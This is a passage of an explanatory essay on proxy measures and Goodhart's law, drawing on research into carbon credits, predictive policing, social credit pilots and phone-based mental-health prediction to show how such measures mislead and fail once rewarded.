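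### What the carbon credit studies found

Carbon credits provide the best evidence of how large this error can get, because sellers must state in writing what would have happened without the project, and researchers can check that claim. Probst and colleagues screened almost 65,000 studies and kept those that compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land outside the project. They found 14 studies covering 2,346 credited projects and 51 studies of similar work that earned no credits. They then calculated the emission reductions supported by the research as a share of the credits issued.

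| Type of project | Share of credits backed by real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another waste gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% |

Of the 972 million credits these projects had received, 812 million probably did not correspond to any real reduction, which leaves about one in six that did. Counting a reduction as zero is slightly harsh, because the studies only failed to detect a statistically significant effect, and a small one may exist. These projects account for only about a fifth of all credits issued, so the average for the rest could be different.

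The Chinese wind farms generate clean electricity, but developers would probably have built them without the credits. Income from credits was small next to income from selling power, and the farms that received it looked no less profitable than those built without it. The problem with the American forest projects was who took part. The rules often compared each forest with the regional average, so owners who had been cutting less than average for decades could enrol and earn credits without changing anything.

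Tang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in more recent work on forests. They compared each of 52 initiatives to reduce deforestation, across 14 countries, with similar areas nearby. According to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre that took part, only 19 per cent met their reported emissions targets. Where credit data were public, about 35 million of up to 228 million credits were likely to represent real reductions.

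Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026), combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. Most did some good, since 36 had less deforestation than their comparison areas. But the projects together claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, that figure falls to about 4.

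They also tested a claim from within the industry that the outside researchers had missed deforestation because they used cruder satellite maps. In the 17 projects with enough data, using the projects' own measurements of the land they protected closed only about 2 per cent of the gap. Most of the gap came from the counterfactual. Projects had compared themselves with forests that were easier to reach and already more thinly wooded, and had then used models that exaggerated future losses. It is uncertain how much each of these contributed, but more accurate monitoring of the protected forest would have changed very little.

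A more serious objection is that the independent comparisons are estimates too. Something the researchers did not measure, such as the value of the land to farmers, could have put the protected forests in greater danger than their matches. The University of Oxford's *Unobserved confounders cannot explain the discrepancy between claimed and actual carbon offsets* tests this possibility. For many of the projects, an unmeasured factor would have to be implausibly strong to justify the credits claimed.

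Probst and colleagues compared two sets of estimates for the same 26 forest projects. Both put the real savings far below the claims, at 10.5 and 18.5 per cent of what was claimed, but the correlation between them across individual projects was only 0.4. This is good reason to trust the overall finding, but less reason to trust the figure for any one project. An organisation scoring individual volunteers or employees would usually have much less data on each person than a satellite collects on a forest, so its estimates would probably be even rougher.

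### What arrests and crime reports measure

Many harmful acts never enter the record. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* gives results from a survey that asks Americans about crimes against them, whether or not they told the police. Victims reported almost half of violent incidents to the police. The share was 73 per cent for robbery, 40 per cent for simple assault and 24 per cent for rape or sexual assault, so police files understate sexual violence far more than robbery.

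Reporting also varies from place to place. Suppose two districts have 100 assaults each. Residents report 60 in the first and 30 in the second, where they trust the police less, and officers make an arrest in half of the reported cases. The files will show 30 arrests in the first district and 15 in the second, so the district whose residents trust the police more will look twice as violent.

The likelihood of an arrest varies too. Many courts use software that scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime, and its developers test it against later arrests. They often regard arrests for violence as the fairest test, because police have less discretion over them than over drug or traffic arrests. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to the police in 16 American states, each with one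 victim and one offender.

Fogliato and colleagues found that arrest rates differed widely by place and type of offence. Within a state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders more often, largely because arrest rates were lower in jurisdictions where a larger share of the offenders were Black. The police may have put fewer resources into less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents with a history of bad treatment may have been less willing to cooperate. Whatever the reason, arrest data for robbery and assault do not generally exaggerate offending by Black people.

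Arrest records can misrepresent where drug use occurs. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. The survey is imperfect because some people hide their drug use from interviewers, but they have more reason to hide it from the police. How much drug possession harms other people is also debatable, which is another reason to be careful about inferring harm from an arrest.

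### How acting on the record can make it worse

Police departments have used crime records to decide where to patrol. Officers then find crimes where they are sent, and those crimes go into the next forecast. Lum and Isaac ran drug-crime records from Oakland through the published algorithm of PredPol, an American company that sold crime forecasts. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. When they assumed that extra patrols uncovered 20 per cent more crime, the algorithm gave steadily higher odds that crime was concentrated in the places it had already picked.

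Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved why this happens in a simple case where one officer covers two areas, A and B. They represent the records as an urn with a red ball for every incident on file in A and a black ball for every incident on file in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

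Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. If patrols were proportional to crime, about 48 per cent of them would go to A. In the model, the officer eventually goes to B every time, because each discovery there makes the next visit to B more likely and nothing corrects the record for A. If the two areas have identical crime rates, the share of visits each receives settles at a level that depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start.

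Incidents that residents report themselves weaken the loop, since residents can report a crime wherever the officer happens to be. The formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives these results for the same two areas:

| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Share of patrols sent to A in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

Here, a weight of one half removes nearly all of the distortion. But the calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally readily, and in reality they don't. Ensign and colleagues also propose giving less weight to each discovery officers make in an area the more often the system sends them there.

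PredPol's founders responded to the Oakland study by pointing out that their Los Angeles forecasts used burglaries and car crime, which the public mostly reports, instead of drug arrests. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed an experiment in three of the city's police divisions. Each day, officers received a map of likely crime spots from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and did not know which they had. The ethnic make-up of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

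This is the only evidence here from real patrols, and it counts against the idea that the software made officers' arrests more biased than they already were. But as The Markup (2021) observed, the comparison was with human analysts, so the result could mean that the two were equally unfair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased. The experiment also could not easily detect a feedback loop, because crimes from both kinds of day went into the same police records, and any distortion that built up there would have affected both maps.

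Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG, that switching from arrests to public reports would solve the problem only if people reported crime at the same rate everywhere. A later simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, supports this. The researchers generated artificial crimes, then removed some according to how often victims in each district report them. The forecasts flagged too few crime hotspots in districts with low reporting, which would leave victims there with less protection.

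The direction of the bias also depends on the city. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive software was fairer and more accurate than the older practice of sending officers to past hot spots, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. Feedback is therefore a risk with any system that learns from its own patrols, but its size in an actual city is still unknown and its direction can't be assumed.

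*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for districts whose reporting pattern differs from that of similar districts. This is more cautious than trying to correct the records by estimating the crimes missing from them. A difference is a reason to investigate, but it can't be converted into a number of unreported offences, because it could reflect distrust of the police, a local recording practice or a real difference in crime.

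### China's social credit pilots

Some local governments in China have tried to combine many kinds of good and bad conduct in a single score. In Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, residents started with 1,000 points and received a letter grade. When the journalist Simina Mistreanu described the scheme in *Foreign Policy* in 2018, residents lost five points for a traffic ticket and gained 30 for a city-level award, such as one for a heroic act. One neighbourhood had introduced its own penalties for abandoning family members, defaming people online and illegally spreading religion.

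Residents can lose points for abandoning a relative, which plainly harms somebody, or for spreading a religion without permission, which mainly offends the authorities. A low total therefore doesn't show whether a resident has hurt anyone. The relative point values are also hard to defend, since nothing in the record establishes that one heroic act makes up for six traffic tickets.

There is little evidence on what the pilots achieved. *Accepting but not engaging with it*, a 2022 article by Haili Li and Genia Kostka, reports that residents accepted the pilots but did not engage with them. Even a large rise in recorded volunteering would not show that people had become more helpful, because volunteering earned points and some of it would have happened anyway.

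China has no single national score that ranks every citizen, although people outside the country often take these pilots for one. The national social credit system, which the State Council set out in a 2014 plan, consists mostly of shared government records, rules for companies and blacklists. The best-known blacklist covers people who fail to obey court judgments, typically by not paying a debt, and can stop them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. In December 2020 the central government told agencies that they needed a legal basis for recording conduct as untrustworthy and for punishing it. Its March 2025 guidelines further developed the shared records and the ways for people to clear their names, but did not create a national score for individuals.

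### Actual and expected results

Even a perfect record of what each person caused would partly be a record of luck. If 100,000 careful drivers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone in a year, and 1,000 reckless drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, then on average the careful drivers will injure ten people and the reckless drivers one. A score based on injuries would give a clean record to about 999 of the 1,000 reckless drivers, and about ten of the eleven drivers it marked down would be careful ones.

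Philosophers disagree about whether the rightness of an act depends on its actual results or on those the person could reasonably expect. An example from the philosopher Frank Jackson supports the second view. A doctor can give a patient with a minor skin complaint a drug that will certainly bring partial relief. Of two other drugs, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Few patients would want a doctor who gambled on one of those two, even though a lucky pick would give the best actual result.

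Actual results are the natural basis for compensating a victim, because they are what the people affected have to live with. They are also easier to establish than what somebody knew at the time. But expected results are usually the better guide for judging a person's conduct, because they depend on what the person could control.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often the outcome occurs. In the model of Baker and colleagues, effort determines only the chance of success. If one worker succeeds 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, they will get the same result on a single task 58 per cent of the time, and the weaker worker will do better 6 per cent of the time. Over several hundred tasks the difference will be obvious. Serious injuries are too rare to distinguish drivers in this way, so an assessor would learn more from speeding or drink-driving, provided that these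 raise the risk of injury.

The forest projects faced a similar choice. Using forecasts rewards expected savings, which sounds fairer because a project can't control the price of beef. But the forecasters earned more when they predicted more deforestation. Under newer rules, independent analysts base the forecast on the average past rate for a whole region. This removes the conflict of interest but still assumes that the future will resemble the past. In regions without projects, later deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100 per cent.

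Swinfield and colleagues recommend issuing credits only afterwards, by comparison with similar forests. The comparison also removes some of the effect of luck. If beef prices fall and farmers everywhere clear less land, the comparison forests also lose fewer trees, so the project gets no credit for the fall in prices. But a fire that struck only the protected forest would still count against the project.

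### Where records of conduct are worth having

Despite these problems, a record of actions is often cheaper and more reliable than asking people what they did. Most methods for crediting cookstoves rely partly on occasional surveys, but Probst and colleagues report that the method that metered stove or fuel use directly had the lowest risk of over-crediting.

Records are particularly useful for predicting more of the same conduct. A lender can use a history of repaid loans to judge whether the borrower will repay the next one, without asking whether the earlier lenders would have been better off lending to someone else. A buyer choosing a supplier can learn a good deal from past delivery dates. Police data can also be useful in this limited way. In the Los Angeles experiments, the algorithm predicted twice as much crime as the analysts did. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American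 Policing Part 6* cautions that the study behind the most favourable results had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol.

A reputation built on records of past actions can encourage good conduct where no contract could, since a supplier who expects buyers to see its delivery record has a reason to deliver on time. But it is a mistake to treat a record that predicts one kind of act as a measure of a person's effect on others. A bank has good reason to check whether a borrower has repaid past loans, but repayment is very little evidence of whether the borrower is a good neighbour.

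## Testing the measure before anything depends on it

A bank can test its records of past repayments by waiting to see who repays the next loan. A company that infers people's moods from their phones has nothing so definite to wait for. It has to compare its estimates with a more trusted measure, and that comparison is easy to do badly. A thorough test has six steps:

1. Choose a criterion.
2. Measure how well the two agree among people whose data did not go into building the proxy.
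3. Repeat the test in another population.
4. Test the proxy on individuals as well as on groups.
5. Test whether it follows changes within one person.
6. Compare its errors between groups.

Most published attempts to measure mental health from phones and watches have not reached the third step. Even a proxy that passes all six steps may stop working once rewards depend on it.

### Choosing a criterion

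The criterion should measure the target itself, over the same period as the proxy. Someone who wants to detect depression can use the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms in the past two weeks, or ask a clinician to rate each person. For passing moods, an app can ask people several times a day how they feel right now. For general wellbeing, researchers usually ask people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole.

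A proxy can match one aspect of wellbeing and miss the others. Zhu, Schoedel and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults*, used two weeks of phone data to sort 553 people into seven lifestyles. The groups differed in positive functioning, which includes energy and clear thinking, but not significantly in overall wellbeing, good mood or satisfaction with relationships. The evidence for that one difference was weak (p = 0.04), since a result like this can easily occur by chance when researchers run four tests.

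The criterion also limits how well any proxy can do, because people's answers are partly noise. On a standard life-satisfaction scale, people's scores correlate at 0.84 with their own scores two months later and at 0.54 with those four years later, according to Chen, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users*. Much of the four-year drop presumably comes from real changes in people's lives, but over two months most of the shortfall is probably noise. If that noise is random, then

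Highest correlation a proxy can reach = √(retest correlation)

With a retest correlation of 0.84, even a perfect proxy would reach only about 0.92.

*Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) analysed survey answers from more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Models that used standard facts about a person, such as age, income and health, explained 10 to 14 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction (R²). Adding everything else in the surveys, apart from other questions about wellbeing and mental health, raised this to about 30 per cent, roughly half of what the retest figures suggest is possible. With the full set of questions, the best machine-learning method explained only one to three percentage points more than ordinary regression.

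A phone records some things that surveys do not ask about, so behavioural data might explain more than 30 per cent of life satisfaction. But the three surveys covered people's health, relationships and finances, and two also covered personality. A company that says its app explains much more than those surveys did should expect hard questions about how it tested the app.

### Testing on people the model has never seen

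One of the easiest mistakes is to test a model on new days from the same people. Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, followed 24 American students for up to a year. Each day the students rated feelings such as sadness, happiness and stress from 0 to 100, while their phones logged movement, location and use. When the researchers held back random days for testing, the phone data explained between 14 and 38 per cent of the variation in the ratings (an R² of 0.14 to 0.38). When they held back whole students instead, R² fell to between −0.11 and 0.01. A negative R² means the model did worse than guessing the average every time.

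The model had probably learned to identify the students. Someone who unlocks their phone 150 times a day and rarely leaves campus can be recognised by those habits, so the model could simply predict that student's usual mood. Phanord and colleagues also built a model that used each student's identity but no behavioural data. It explained 17 to 50 per cent of the variation, and adding the phone data made almost no difference.

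Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on a larger group in *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*. They gave Apple Watches to people with depression, asked them 15 questions about how they felt at the time, and built their model without any data from 50 of the 245 participants. They scored the results by area under the curve (AUC). For sadness, this is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random moment when someone felt sad than to a random moment when someone didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

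The models beat chance on 12 of the 15 questions, but only slightly. The AUC was 0.573 for sadness and 0.586 for feeling energetic. For happiness it was 0.508, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. When they compared only people who felt extremely sad with those who did not feel sad at all, the AUC rose to 0.71. Phone and watch data therefore carry some information about strangers' moods, mainly extreme ones.

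### Testing in another population

Holding back some participants for testing is not enough if all the participants come from the same university or clinic. Students at one university share a timetable, a climate and often a bus route, and a model can depend on any of these.

*Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that used phones or wearables to monitor diagnosed mental disorders. Only one study tested its model on outside data. Half had 60 participants or fewer, and 19 recorded behaviour for a week or less. One model detected anxiety with 92 per cent accuracy, but that figure is hard to interpret without a test on outside data. Another review, *Applying AI in the Context of the Association Between Device-Based Assessment*, covered 49 studies of physical activity and mental health, 35 of which had 100 participants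 or fewer.

Long studies are rarer still. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* (Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues, 2025) searched almost 13,000 records and found nine studies that had tracked people with depression for at least 12 weeks. Four reported accuracy, which ranged from 81 to 91 per cent.

Results look much worse in large, mixed groups. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, used two weeks of location, sleep and phone-use data to predict depression among 650 people across the United States. Their best model had an AUC of 0.55. They expected this because similar tools had done about as badly in other large samples. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (2021) had reached the same conclusion about location data.

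In *Passive Smartphone Sensors for Detecting Psychopathology*, Ringwald, King and colleagues (2025) tracked 557 adults for 15 days and found that all six of the broad types of mental health problem they studied were associated with differences in phone-recorded behaviour. But an association across hundreds of people can be real yet too weak to identify which of them are ill.

Newer methods have improved on these results a little. In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe a person's recent behaviour in words and then predict anxiety and depression from the description alone. The idea was that "a more disrupted routine" might mean the same thing in two populations even if the raw numbers did not. They tested the model on whole datasets it had not learned from, where older methods often do hardly better than guessing the average. Its errors were 3 to 10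 per cent smaller than those of the best methods that did not use language models.

In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues at Google (2026) trained a model on sensor records from five million people, then tested it on 13,985 others with 35 prediction tasks, eight of them about mental health. It beat models built on hand-picked features in 34 of the 35. The more revealing comparison was with models that used only demographic information, which it beat in 24 of 30 tasks. In the other six, demographic information alone predicted at least as well as the sensor data. Any proxy should be compared with a simple baseline like this, because a proxy that beats chance may still add nothing to what the organisation already knows.

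### Counties and individuals

A proxy that works for groups can fail for the individuals in them. In a large study of social media posts, one proxy even pointed in opposite directions at the two levels.

In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of scoring tweets for wellbeing across 1,208 American counties. They collected more than a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015, identified the county each came from, and checked the scores against 1.73 million responses to a Gallup wellbeing survey from the same years.

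Two of the most popular methods count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) has a fixed list of words that express positive emotion. LabMT gives each of about 10,000 common words a happiness score, based on ratings by paid online workers. Both methods got the direction wrong. Counties whose tweets scored as more positive tended to have lower life satisfaction, with correlations of −0.21 for LIWC and −0.27 for LabMT.

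A few very common words caused most of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive words that LIWC found, and all three were more common in counties with lower incomes and lower wellbeing. People write "lol" when something is funny, but also to flirt, to be sarcastic or to soften a remark. Conversely, some negative words, such as "frustrating", "embarrassing" and "weird", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them more.

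A word can be associated with higher wellbeing within each county but lower wellbeing across counties. Suppose people in a poor county write "love" 12 times per thousand words and rate their lives at 6 out of 10 on average, while people in a rich county write it 6 times and rate their lives at 7. Within each county, people who write "love" more often may well be slightly happier than their neighbours, but anyone who compares only the county averages will conclude that people who use the word more are less happy.

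When Jaidka and colleagues removed the three words from LIWC, its correlation with happiness went from −0.13 to 0.13. Removing 15 words from LabMT moved its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16. The repair was easy, but they knew which words to remove only because they had the Gallup survey to check against. A company that used LIWC without such a survey would have had no sign that its happiness scores tended to be lower in happier places.

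Models that learned from data which language goes with high wellbeing did much better. The best, trained directly on county tweets and Gallup answers, reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. Reweighting the samples to match the population changed the results little. In a smaller set of counties, models built on tweets from 2012–13 also predicted wellbeing in 2015–16, with a small loss of accuracy. Anyone who wanted to use posts today would need to repeat the test, since a platform's users and their slang change.

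Those correlations are less impressive given that an index of income and education alone correlated at 0.59 with a county's life satisfaction. When Jaidka and colleagues controlled for income and education, most of the links between language and wellbeing shrank considerably, although some of the trained models still captured extra differences in happiness. A government that already has census data would therefore learn less from tweets than a correlation of 0.64 suggests.

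The results were far weaker for individuals. Jaidka and colleagues tested the same methods on 2,321 Facebook users who had answered the survey questions themselves. LIWC's positive words now correlated in the right direction, but only at 0.04. The trained models stayed below 0.25, so they explained at most about 6 per cent of the variation. Chen and colleagues did somewhat better with Facebook posts, reaching 0.36 in a test on 739 users, or about 13 per cent of the variation. Individual quirks largely cancel out across a county, so a method that maps counties reasonably well could still be useless for deciding which employee needs help.

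### What a flag means for one person

It is hard to tell from a correlation how often an organisation will be wrong when it acts on a measure. Suppose an employer screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom are in distress, with a test that is right 80 per cent of the time both for people in distress and for everyone else. The test flags 40 of the 50 people in distress and misses 10, but it also flags 190 of the other 950. Of the 230 people flagged, only 40, about one in six, are in distress.

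In general,

Share of flags that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of people in distress, *s* is the share of them that the test flags, and *t* is the share of everyone else that it correctly clears. With *s* and *t* both at 0.8, the answer depends heavily on how common distress is:

| In distress, out of 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
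|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 460 | 368 | 108 | 77% |

The last row matches Adler and colleagues' data, in which 46 per cent of the questionnaire scores indicated significant depression. Studies often recruit many people who are ill in order to have enough cases to learn from. The same test will then look far more useful in the study than it would be in an ordinary workplace.

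Overall accuracy can mislead as well. In the workplace with 50 people in distress, a test that flagged nobody would be right 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy of 81 to 91 per cent, as in the studies that Amin and colleagues reviewed, could be excellent or worthless depending on how many participants were depressed. A developer should report separately how many distressed people the test finds and how many others it flags by mistake.

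Whether 190 mistaken flags are acceptable depends on how the flags are used. If each flagged person gets a message with the number of a counselling service, the mistakes probably do little harm. If a flag can affect a promotion or an insurance premium, the employer will have wronged 190 people to identify 40.

### Following one person over time

A proxy for whether a treatment is working needs to change when the patient's condition does. A model like the one that identified students by their habits could distinguish a cheerful person from a gloomy one for months without detecting that the gloomy one had recovered.

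Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, tested whether behaviour recorded by a phone and a watch could predict the severity of depressive symptoms. Adults with recurrent depression rated their symptoms every evening for up to a year while the devices recorded their behaviour. Of the 15 who took part, 11 provided enough data. The researchers trained a separate model for each patient on at least 60 days of data and tested it on the days that followed. To succeed, the model had to predict symptoms better than a forecast that repeated the patient's own average from the training period.

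Linear models beat that forecast for 8 of the 11 patients. They reduced the average error by 0.05 to 1.23 points on a scale from 0 to 20, so the benefit ranged from negligible to possibly useful. More flexible models also beat it for eight patients, but not the same eight, and no single type of data was the most informative for everyone. With so few patients, some of these successes may be luck. The method also needs about two months of daily ratings before it can make predictions, so it loses much of the convenience of not having to ask patients.

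A forecast of change also needs a fair comparison. In *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 95 South Korean adults twice, two weeks apart. A model then predicted whether each person's depression score had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Its AUC was 0.74 with the person's starting score as an input and 0.57 without it.

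Starting scores help predict change because people who begin with an unusually high score tend to score lower the next time, whatever they have done in between, and people who begin at zero cannot go down. The figure of 0.57 is therefore the better guide to what the phone data contributed.

### Comparing errors between groups

A test can perform reasonably well on average and still fail some of the people it is meant for. Suppose that 40 of the 50 people in distress in the workplace example work days and 10 work nights. If the test finds 36 of the day workers and 4 of the night workers, it still finds 40 of the 50, but it finds 90 per cent of those on the day shift and only 40 per cent of those on the night shift.

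Adler and colleagues looked for differences of this kind in their depression model. The model was no better than chance at identifying who was depressed among people with family incomes below $20,000 (AUC 0.46), people without health insurance (0.45) and Black participants (0.50).

The score also often misranked people from different employment groups. When an employed person with depression was compared with a healthy person who was not employed, the depressed person received the higher risk score only 43 per cent of the time. An employer or insurer that ranked everybody by this score would tend to rate healthy people without jobs as higher risk than depressed people with jobs.

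Adler and colleagues trace these errors to behaviour that means different things in different groups. Younger people use their phones more than older people. If a model treats heavy phone use as a sign of depression, a healthy 20-year-old can look more depressed than a depressed 70-year-old. Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, makes the same point about movement, which depends on a person's job, income and culture as well as their state of mind. Somebody who stays at home all day may be depressed, or may just be retired or working remotely.

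Small studies cannot establish whether a model is fair. Kim and colleagues' model correctly predicted changes in anxiety for 70 per cent of older participants and 50 per cent of younger ones. With fewer than 50 people in each group, even a gap that large was not statistically significant, but the study does not show that the model works equally well for both.

All these comparisons assume that the criterion is equally good for every group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), describes the best-known case in which it wasn't. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra-care programmes. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

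The algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so a developer who checked them against actual costs would have found little wrong. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from about 18 per cent to 47 per cent.

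The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. Most of the improvement came from changing what the algorithm predicted. Medical spending, like an arrest, partly reflects what an institution chose to do, so predicting it more accurately would have reproduced the same bias. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, and told the company to stop using it unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

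### When the survey is wrong

Asking people about their wellbeing avoids that mistake, but surveys can also give the wrong weight to what matters. In a 2012 study, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones gave people hypothetical choices and asked which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. Kimball writes in Supply Side Liberal's *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart’s Law* that people were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to expect it to raise their happiness or life satisfaction.

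Kimball infers from this that such surveys give too little weight to what money buys. Somebody might take a stressful, well-paid job to put their children through university, expecting to be no happier but still thinking it the better life. A hedonist could reply that the survey is right and the choice is a mistake, while a desire theorist would be more inclined to trust the choice. The study cannot settle which view is right. But if a proxy based on spending and a life-satisfaction survey give different results, the survey is not necessarily wrong. Kimball thinks conventional economic indicators give income too much weight.

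A fault of this kind may do little harm while researchers use the survey only to test other measures, but it becomes more serious if a government tries to raise the survey score. If people's ratings give too little weight to the future, a government with a fixed budget would raise the score most by cutting education and spending the money on something voters enjoy now. Reported life satisfaction could rise while people's lives got worse by their own standards, even if every respondent answered honestly and every official meant well.

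Kimball concludes that a single question is safe as a policy target only if its score can never rise while overall wellbeing falls, and probably no question about happiness or life satisfaction meets that condition. He, Benjamin, Heffetz and Kristen Cooper think combining many questions into one index is more promising, although nobody has settled how to do it. The four economists still want governments to survey wellbeing routinely and use the results alongside economic statistics, but not yet as a rival to them.

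## Predicting how the measure will fail once it is rewarded

Suppose residents of a town use an app to log their good deeds, such as driving a neighbour to hospital. The council surveys the people who were helped and finds that residents with higher scores do more good. The council repeats the test in other districts, gets the same result, and then offers a year of free bus travel to the highest scorers.

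The survey shows how residents behaved when nothing depended on their score. To predict what they will do now, the council has to consider several mechanisms, some of which don't involve cheating. Each requires a different remedy. For example, stricter checks on entries would catch invented deeds, but wouldn't help if residents started to neglect good deeds that the app can't record.

### Four mechanisms

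Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can lose its link to the target, and all of them could affect the town's app.

The *regressional* mechanism operates whenever somebody picks the highest scores on an imperfect measure. Picking the top-scoring residents favours those who do a lot of good, but also those who live next to the hospital or never forget to log anything.

The *extremal* mechanism operates when scores leave the range in which anyone tested the measure. If nobody in the survey logged more than ten deeds a week, the council has no evidence about someone who logs sixty. The link between score and benefit may be a curve that looks straight up to ten deeds and bends after that. Or the link may change above a certain point, for example if the only people who log sixty deeds are families sharing one account. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads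 too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

In the *causal* mechanism, the organiser changes something that moves the score without moving the target. The council might notice that residents who open the app every day do the most good, and send everyone a daily reminder to open it. Residents would then log more of the deeds they were already doing. In a subtler example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher coaches pupils in general exam technique. Marks may rise on two tests whose results used to be correlated, but the correlation will probably weaken, because differences in exam technique partly produced it.

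The *adversarial* mechanism operates when people affect the score while pursuing their own aims. A resident who wants the bus pass might log one trip to the shops as three deeds. A council candidate might do good deeds mainly to win over undecided voters rather than to win the prize, and the council would then be honouring the candidate for campaigning.

A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that Goodhart's original remark doesn't seem to have been about the regressional mechanism. Both points are fair. Residents who game the app may push scores into an untested range or break a causal link, so "adversarial" describes who causes the failure more than how it happens. But whatever Goodhart meant, a council that ignored the regressional mechanism would misjudge its winners even if every resident were honest.

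### Why the winners do less good than their scores suggest

Say that scores and benefits both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and that they correlate at 0.5. The top 1 per cent of residents then average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the score, but only 1.33 on the benefit. In general,

Expected benefit = correlation × score

where both are in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the average.

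If the town has 10,000 residents and 100 of them win a pass, only about 13 of the winners will be among the 100 people who did the most good. Among the winners, the score correlates only weakly with benefit (about 0.18), because their scores are all similar while the good they did varies a lot.

The winners are still far better than a random group, whose average would be zero, but taking their scores at face value would be a mistake. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, illustrates the same mechanism with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. It suggests that this is the easiest of the four mechanisms to correct for, since anyone who knows how loosely height correlates with ability can adjust for it. The extremal mechanism is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

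### When picking fewer people stops helping

When true benefit and error both follow bell curves, each rise in the cut-off further increases the average benefit of the people selected. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a score as the true benefit plus an error, and show that this result depends on how common very large errors are.

The table gives figures for an example town where each resident's benefit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The three kinds of error have the same spread, so the score correlates with benefit at 0.55 in every column.

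| Share of residents picked | Average benefit with normal errors | With exponential errors | With power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 25% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
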